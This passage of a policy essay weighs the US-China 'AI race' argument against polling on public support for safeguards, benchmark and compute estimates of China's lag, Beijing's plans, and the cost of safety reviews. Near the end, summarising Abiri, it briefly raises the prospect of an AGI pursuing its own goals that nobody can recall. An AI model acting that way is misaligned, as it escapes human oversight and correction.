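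| Balara | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026 to rate the importance of several government goals, without having to choose between them. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on human control, workers and innovation, but differed on competition with other countries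 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even among Republicans, 54% thought the pace was too fast.

### How much depends on the question

Groups with a stake in the answer commission many of these polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers who want copyright protection from AI companies. The poll's finding agrees with AP-NORC's, and that agreement is a better reason to believe the finding than the campaign's poll alone.

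ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI rules, asked Republican voters how the federal government should approach "risky AI systems". Half chose a safety review like the one for new drugs, 41% chose government approval before release and 9% chose neither. The question did not list lighter regulation as an option. Another question suggested that Trump could use face-to-face talks to make China accept American rules on AI. That wording made the rivalry with China a reason to support rules, so mentioning China doesn't always push answers in the same direction.

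Survey questions can also presuppose a race. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely it was that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to war. Respondents who doubted that there was an arms race could express that doubt only by giving a low number.

People also agree with arguments on both sides. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 people with a proposal to test AI programs before companies could use them for decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. Respondents then read arguments for and against it. About 60% were convinced by the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 83% were convinced by the opening argument for testing, and 79% finally favored the proposal. A poll that asked only about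 innovation could have reported, accurately, that most Americans worry that regulation would hurt it.

That is a reason to be cautious about one of the better results for the deregulators. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters a quotation from David Sacks without naming him. It called for the country to "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape, but didn't mention any safeguard that would be removed. More voters agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%), and a large share took neither side. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption of state AI laws, so they had no reason to favor Sacks.

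### Does a warning about China change minds?

To find out how the race message affects opinion, researchers must choose at random who hears it and compare the groups. Such experiments appear to be rare in this field, even though politicians have used the message for years.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, ran one on 2,000 Americans in 2018, which it describes in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* and *Additional data analysis results*. Some respondents read a short news article with one of three messages, and a control group read none:

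- A National Security Council official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking was the source for a similar warning, joined to an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One called for more spending on military AI to keep from falling behind China, and the other called for cooperation with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

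The call to stay ahead of China did little to change people's preferences. The Musk article reduced agreement with military spending by 27%, by GovAI's figures. But the Hawking article gave much the same warning and had little effect, so the difference may come from the messenger or from chance. Respondents also didn't treat the two policies as opposites. Their views on one were almost unrelated to their views on the other, with a correlation of only −0.05.

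The experiment compared people who read different messages about an AI race with a control group that read only that "an AI arms race is beginning", so it can't show how the race framing itself affects opinion. It also asked about military spending and cooperation, not about safety rules.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger shift with a weaker method. It asked people about the pace of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, apparently from 19%, though two-thirds still didn't choose that option. The increase is the best evidence that the warning works on some people. But the group had no comparison sample, and people who are asked the same question before and after a warning can easily guess what the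 pollster is looking for.

The Maryland survey presented respondents with something close to a race argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the argument, countries that refused to sign the treaty, or cheated on it, would gain an advantage, and "we should not tie our arm behind our back". The argument also included points about accuracy and soldiers' safety, and 60% found it convincing as a whole. Majorities in both parties still favored the treaty, according to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland.

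A better test would be to show a random half of the sample a warning about China and then ask everyone about one safeguard, such as testing a model before its release.

### China and other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in the United States, China and five other countries the same questions in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might aim to protect people from AI harms and come from governments, while the other aims to strengthen innovation and comes from technology firms. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices.

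Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preference was strong in the United States. In China the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Chinese respondents were still among the most supportive of regulating AI at all, along with British and American respondents.

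Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but those in the two leading AI powers did not. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suspect that competition explains this. The Fox News poll also found Americans divided, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently. Rivalry may therefore weaken public support for joint rules without weakening support for domestic ones. However, the experiment never mentioned a race, so it can't show this directly.

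For an earlier paper, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, two researchers at Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University in April 2024. They asked a question that pollsters had already put to Americans, about pausing the development of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. According to the Jamestown Foundation's version of the paper, the students were less favorable to a pause than American adults had been a year earlier, when between 51% and 61% supported one. The students are a poor match for the American public, because they attend China's two most prestigious universities and many of them might hope to work in AI.

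Answers from China are also harder to interpret because people there can't organize or criticize policy freely. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent".

### What people closer to policy think

Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with people who had high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs. This elite group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. The researchers say the gap fits other surveys, citing a Pew comparison of AI experts with the public. If officials mostly talk to people in this group, they may underestimate how much voters want safeguards. However, the group was defined by income, education and occupation, so its views may differ from those of White House advisers.

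*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed people in government, whose support for AI regulation rose between 2022 and 2023 and was lower among Republicans. But these were local officials answering a general question, two years before DeepSeek's release made the race central to Washington's AI policy.

Academic writing offers a rough guide to what specialists think. The reviews by Hatz and by He and Heeks found more criticism than support for calling the competition as a whole an arms race or a cold war. But people who dislike a label have more reason to write about it, and a scholar could reject the word "race" and still think a particular rule too burdensome. Ortutay and Sanders note that several heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. These executives know the technology well and would normally profit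 from speed, so expertise in AI doesn't lead everyone to accept the race argument, though a handful of executives can't show what most AI researchers believe.

### Which audience counts

Politicians can often ignore these majorities because few people base their vote on AI. In a July 2026 survey by Puck (2026), only 4% of voters named AI as the country's first or second most important issue. The parties haven't given voters a clear choice either. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey that month, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but Republicans still had a small edge on the issue in a *New York Times*/Siena poll the same month (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

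Toscano and Stone tried to measure the electoral risk. They told each respondent about one candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for limiting state AI regulation made little difference to Republican voters nationally, but many in Michigan and Louisiana said it made them less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting their own votes, so these answers are better evidence of which positions are popular than of how many seats a party would lose by taking them.

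The president or Congress can act on the race argument without convincing the public, as Blair did with the Iraq war. The argument can therefore succeed as a securitizing move even if most voters reject its conclusion, as long as AI stays low on their list of concerns. It is more fragile than it looks from Washington, because a serious accident or a wave of layoffs could quickly make AI a higher priority for voters.

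Officials who relax a safeguard in the nation's name can't claim that the public asked for it, but they could still be right that speed is needed. Many Americans believed in a nonexistent missile gap, and a public that doubts the need for speed could be just as mistaken. Officials may also have secret intelligence about Chinese systems that survey respondents haven't seen. But this defense depends on what the evidence about China shows, and Eisenhower's critics were equally sure that they knew enough about Soviet missiles.

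## How close is China, and is it trying to win the same race?

Much of the evidence on Chinese AI is public, so outsiders can check many of the claims officials make about it. How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. China's best downloadable model is about three months behind the best American products on general tests, and Chinese models are six or seven months behind on hacking. The gap in computing power is far larger, with the United States ahead by seven to nine times. Chinese actors also differ in their goals. Beijing's published plans are mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, but several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

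### Months behind on tests

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measure, dated December 3, 2026. It measures each major open-weight model's lag from the day the public could first use a proprietary model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

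A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and 93 days a month later, though neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed. A reported widening or narrowing of a few weeks may therefore only reflect when the gap was measured. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1, which was called a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release, about twice as far as Kimi was at its own.

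Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones because American companies publish some too, although the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the labs could be longer or shorter than the gap between their products.

Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Its *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that four months equalled 8 points on this scale, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

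In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on two slightly older Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

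The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on published questions, sometimes by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts American labs six to nine months ahead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November.

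| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open-weight models, public and private tests | 4–6 and 8–10 months |
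| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | American and Chinese labs | 6–9 months |

Stanford University's AI Index concluded earlier in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Later measurements show that the U.S. still has a small lead. China looks stronger on the Artificial Analysis scale, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points when it launched in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

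Nearly all these figures are in months, so the premise that China is close is correct for finished models. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Counting cooling towers

Counting China's AI chips is harder than comparing test scores. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, started with satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the machines inside can use. One zone had so few cooling towers that they ruled it out as a site for powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling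 for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapor above a cooling tower and traces of moving fans helped show that the site was operating, though one of the four buildings was not yet running.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use, to work out that the site probably held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which makes the site equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% confidence range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

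Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at 7, while Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought puts it at 9 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). An older survey of large installations, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had 75% in the United States and 15% in China, but it counted different things, so the difference between the surveys isn't evidence of a trend.

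National totals of computing power are incomplete because companies in China can rent American or Southeast Asian computers, and smugglers don't report the chips they bring in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power without better information about customers. It also explains that an "H100-equivalent" is only a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. Peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter a great deal in practice.

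None of this is likely to close a gap of seven to one soon. In September 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia, by Epoch AI's projections. But Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

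China has plenty of electricity, which could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). More power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips. The forecast could still be wrong about manufacturing. Testifying to a House committee on China in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited reports that Chinese factories aim to raise advanced chip output fivefold within one to two years, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. He thinks commercial use of that machine is probably years away.

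### Why three months and 7% are both true

The two numbers measure different things. Three months is the delay before a Chinese company publishes a model as good as an earlier American one. Seven percent is one Chinese site's computing power as a share of that at the world's largest site.

The gap between individual labs is also much smaller than site or national totals suggest. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up by as much, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed does follow the square root of computing power, a lab needs four times the computing power to work twice as fast.

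Following is also cheaper than leading. Chan lists ways Chinese labs save computing power, such as designs that switch on only part of a model for each piece of text. They also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of disguised accounts. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and credits Chinese researchers with real inventions. By one count, as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese.

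A lab can stay three months behind the leader for years on a modest budget by copying each of the leader's steps. But it can't overtake the leader that way, and in most versions of the race argument the fear is that China will overtake. To do so, Chinese labs would need to make their own discoveries faster than American labs do, with less computing power for experiments. DeepSeek has shown that this is possible for particular techniques, though not yet for the frontier as a whole.

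The difference in computing power matters more once the models exist. Each running copy of a model needs chips, so even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy or armed forces, by Parrack's estimate. If AI systems take over more of AI research, a country with more chips can also run more of them as researchers, and its lead in months could grow. This advantage would be weaker if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, a possibility Parrack considers. Even so, the mechanism behind the dominance doctrine, in which AI speeds up AI research, currently favors the United States.

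Whether the gap lasts will depend partly on money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than ability. It criticizes the claim that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" as one that spreads because it is a simple story.

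### Where China is ahead

Chinese companies' free models earn little money but have many users. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama. Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Qwen. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company can download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. American companies earn far more from their models, which suggests that customers will still pay for the best models.

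China also has an advantage in putting AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese firms already make the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. Chan still considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars, and American companies the leaders in the models that control robots. Chinese companies also supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

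### What Beijing's documents ask for

Under the State Council's 2017 plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Most of the plan is about industry, public services and research, but it also calls for AI to support military command, war games and weapons. Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about the "high ground" in AI in 2018. In April 2025 he asked it for national mobilization and self-reliance in chips and basic software, said AI work should be strongly oriented toward applications, and warned of unprecedented risks.

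The State Council's AI+ Initiative, released in August 2025, is the most detailed of these documents. It sets targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is less dramatic than the English one because it can also mean AI with many uses.

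Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that China is running other races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is near. After Zhipu and DeepSeek released strong models in 2024, they write, the government pushed harder for companies to adopt AI rather than starting a national AGI project.

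This last point is stronger evidence than the wording of any plan because it shows what officials did when AGI began to look more attainable. But it is more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since then.

### Reasons to doubt the documents

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The absence of a Chinese state project doesn't distinguish the two countries very well, because the American government has no AGI project either. In both countries, companies are trying to build it. The Chinese companies have much less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, Transformer reports, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

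China could also reach AGI without pursuing it. If better general-purpose models eventually become AGI, a country that wants them for its factories will get there too, a little later. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, are among the Chinese scientists who doubt this route. They argue that true AGI has to interact with the physical world. China's heavy spending on robots could therefore mean either that Beijing prefers practical uses or that it is pursuing AGI by a different route.

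Public documents are weak evidence about military plans because no government publishes all of them. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defense. A secret AGI program is possible, but it would need many chips and a lot of cooling, and analysts can look for both. Transformer found no move by the government to centralize computing power, which a state effort to build AGI the American way would need. That doesn't prove there is no program, but a continued failure to find one should lower estimates of how likely it is, just as the empty Soviet launch sites should have lowered estimates of how many missiles the Soviets had.

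China's leaders could also decide within months to join the race, and the talent, data centers and companies would already be in place. The claim that China *could* join is easier to defend than the claim that it already has, and it is enough to justify this fear. But it describes a worst case and doesn't predict what China will do.

### Two claims made in Washington

In 2023, Alexandr Wang claimed that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The first item on the Cold War checklist, what is being counted, is enough to cast doubt on that claim. If he meant all investment, he was badly wrong, since Stanford's AI Index for 2024 counted $67 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2023 and less than $8 billion in China. State funds would add to the Chinese total, but they would have had to be enormous to reverse the ratio.

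He may have meant military spending, since he was speaking to a House Armed Services subcommittee. That claim could be true, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it, because the army doesn't publish its AI budget. It would also involve much less money. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, and three times that is $5.4 billion, less than 1% of what the four big American companies planned to spend in 2026.

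Sam Altman's 2017 claim that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" is weaker. A specific project should leave evidence, such as a budget, a site or a director, but none has become public in the nine years since. The American company Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market at the time, so a project on that scale would probably have shown up in its sales. The strongest Chinese open-weight model today comes from Moonshot, a private startup founded in 2023.

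Chan compares China's effort to build a self-sufficient semiconductor industry to a Manhattan Project for chips. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around foreign controls. The effort is decades old, but Chan thinks American restrictions, first under Trump and then in October 2022, greatly accelerated it. More chips would help a Chinese AGI project if there were one, but they would also help with Beijing's other priorities.

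### Which races are under way

The evidence of a contest is strongest for diffusion and economic growth. China's government wants to win both, says so in its main plans, and is ahead in some parts of them. There is also good evidence of a contest in military AI, since both countries are developing it, but public sources don't show who is ahead, and chatbot tests can't show it either.

The evidence shows that Chinese companies, some of which want AGI, are three to nine months behind American companies. It does not show that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, or that China is about to overtake the United States with a fraction of the chips, so it supports a narrower claim than the one usually made in Washington. The Chinese companies' pursuit still deserves attention, because they could take the lead if American companies stopped advancing for longer than that gap.

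## Would safeguards cost the United States its lead?

The United States leads China by roughly three to nine months, so a safeguard could erase that lead only by stopping development for about that long. Few of the rules now in dispute would do that by themselves. Small delays can add up, though, and a one-month delay could matter much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Selling advanced chips to China may well shrink the lead more than a short safety review would.

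### The case for relaxing the rules

Supporters of lighter rules often cite the internet as a precedent. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz recalls that both parties chose to regulate it lightly thirty years ago, and he credits that choice with decades of American dominance in technology. He argues that criminal, contract, child safety and consumer protection laws already cover AI, so new state laws mostly duplicate them. His SANDBOX Act would let a company ask for a two-year waiver from a federal rule that hindered it. The company would still have to limit risks to health and consumers and disclose incidents, and Congress would learn which rules agencies waived most often. This is more careful than repealing rules, because each waiver has a time limit and produces evidence.

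David Sacks worries more about conflicts between states. "You have fifty different states running in fifty different directions," he said in a December 2025 interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), adding that this would be hard on startups. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators that varying state laws give "more power" to big companies that can afford to comply, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills would burden small developers with no ties to the state. According to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could hand it to China.

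Cruz fears that a Chinese victory would produce a world order "where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". In a 2023 passage reproduced in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*, Marc Andreessen predicted how this might happen, with the Chinese Communist Party spreading its AI wherever it supplies 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or offers apps like TikTok. This harm is plausible and serious, but it would come through diffusion rather than the sudden disarmament that the dominance doctrine predicts. Chinese open-weight models are already spreading abroad while American companies lead at the frontier, so keeping that lead doesn't prevent the spread.

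The urgency comes from the dominance doctrine's idea that AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the heavy use of AI coding agents may be an early stage of this speedup.

This case is coherent, but its parts support different policies. Conflicting state laws are a reason for one national rule, which could be strict. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary in favor of preemption, concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" but presents its uniformity as an advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that preemption without federal standards would hurt competitiveness. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*,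 sees varied state laws as parallel experiments that reveal good ideas faster than one regulator could find them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that by September 2026 Sacks was arguing that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval system. Liability is attractive in a race because a company doesn't have to wait for approval before it releases a model. But it works mainly by making companies pay after something has gone wrong, so it is little help against irreversible harm.

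### What compliance costs

Advocates rarely put numbers on the burden of safeguards, and careful measurements are hard to find. The most specific figures come from an automated summary for investors by AllMind AI. It reports that PerceptIn, a startup that made self-driving vehicles, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but spent more than $344,000 on each deployment. It also cites an industry estimate that compliance adds about 17% to costs, but doesn't explain which rules or companies the estimate covers.

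An unexpected bill of $344,000 could put a startup out of business, but it is about half a millionth of the $650 billion that four large American companies planned to spend in 2026. The cost of putting vehicles on the road is also a poor guide to the cost of testing a language model.

The same summary mentions a Harvard analysis in which tripling a firm's fixed compliance costs turns a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. If revenue stays the same, the firm must already have been spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. Some small firms may spend that much, but the leading AI labs almost certainly don't.

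Disclosure rules seem to place little burden on those labs. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, proposes requiring frontier developers to assess severe risks and publish how they manage them. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that a carefully drafted duty of this kind is "not a major burden on large developers", since most of them already write such documents. *China's AI Policies*, a comparison of Chinese and American rules by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, finds that compliance with American state disclosure laws has often been a formality. This suggests that the burden is small, though the benefit may be small too.

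The complaint about compliance is most convincing for small companies, and it matters more for competition and diffusion than for who has the best model. A legislature can address much of the complaint by exempting small developers.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in "Mutually Assured Deregulation" (2025, revised 2026) that giving up oversight to win the AI race fails as a policy even if national security is all that matters. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", or in short "win first, tidy up later".

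Abiri's best evidence is against the first assumption, that a burst of speed produces a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to open publication, leaks, researchers changing jobs, and falling costs. The price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of text) in about two years.

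Some of his figures exaggerate the trend. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were scoring so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between them. The later measurements also complicate his conclusion, because although Chinese companies match each American model within months, American companies keep releasing better ones and have stayed ahead.

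Abiri concedes that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Believers in the dominance doctrine think it would, and that even less than a year might be enough. His data are good evidence against the idea that a few months of deregulation would produce a comfortable lead for decades, but the believers' argument doesn't depend on a lead that long.

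The second assumption is that rules slow innovation enough to matter. Abiri disputes this by relying heavily on analogy, especially with environmental law. He argues that California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars helped create Tesla, and he cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as proof that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. But in his footnote he describes that research as being about productivity, not innovation. A review he cites elsewhere concludes only that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

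Even if he is right about cars, the comparison to AI is weak. California's rule created a market for the product it wanted companies to invent, but a test for dangerous abilities doesn't create demand for a more capable model. Carmakers also had many years to adapt, while an AI company with a three-month lead can't wait a decade to benefit from a rule.

His example from medicine is more useful, though it supports both sides. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and set it deadlines, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. That shows funding and deadlines can make a regulator much faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead in AI.

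Little of Abiri's other evidence concerns AI regulation directly. IBM says it cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58% after adopting standards for recording where data came from, but that figure is the company's own account of its program. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His evidence supports the claim that good rules need not slow companies down, which is weaker than the claim that rules speed them up.

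Sacks said that Biden's executive order had hamstrung American companies. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which allows a rough test of that claim. If the order had been holding the companies back, their lead should have grown afterward. Instead, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about half as far behind American models at its release in November 2026 as DeepSeek-R1 had been when Trump revoked the order. Chinese investment and American chip policy also changed in that time, so this doesn't prove that the order was harmless. But it fits the view of the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap and denies that American regulation is the reason.

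The third assumption is that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri considers three periods. In the near term, cheap fakes help hostile governments and criminals. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. Abiri thinks the best defenses against fakes, such as records of where an image came from, need legal backing. Within a few years, AI could help more people make biological weapons, so someone has to check models and screen DNA orders. In the long term, nobody may be able to recall an AGI that pursues its own goals.

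These are good reasons to think that the harm from having no safeguards is large, but they don't show how much of it any particular American rule would prevent. If a Chinese company gives away a model with the same dangerous ability a few months later, an American rule on its own delays the harm by only those months. The short lead that makes racing look futile therefore also limits what one country's safeguards can achieve. Abiri proposes international coordination but admits that the race makes it harder.

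He is also careless in places. He says Meta's Llama-3 leaked within days and refers to an "Orca-2025 incident", but the works he cites for these claims concern earlier Llama models.

### How much of the lead would a review use up?

A simple formula helps in thinking about delay:

remaining lead = *L* − *d* × *s*

Here *L* is the lead in months (earlier it stood for the cost of losing), *d* is the length of a review in months, and *s* is the share of that time during which development stops. The table uses *L* = 3 as an illustration. Its two review lengths are close to the 90 and 30 days in the two versions of the 2026 executive order.

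| Length of review | Lead left if all development stops (*s* = 1) | Lead left if a tenth stops (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.9 months |

*s* matters more than the length of the review. A three-month review that barely interrupts work delays a company less than a one-month review that stops everything. Nobody seems to have measured *s*, but it is probably low for a check on a finished model, because the company can keep training the next one. It would be higher if the engineers who build models also had to run the tests, or if the company needed the income and user feedback from each release. A rule that kept a company from using its new model inside its own labs would raise *s* further, because AI now does much of the engineering.

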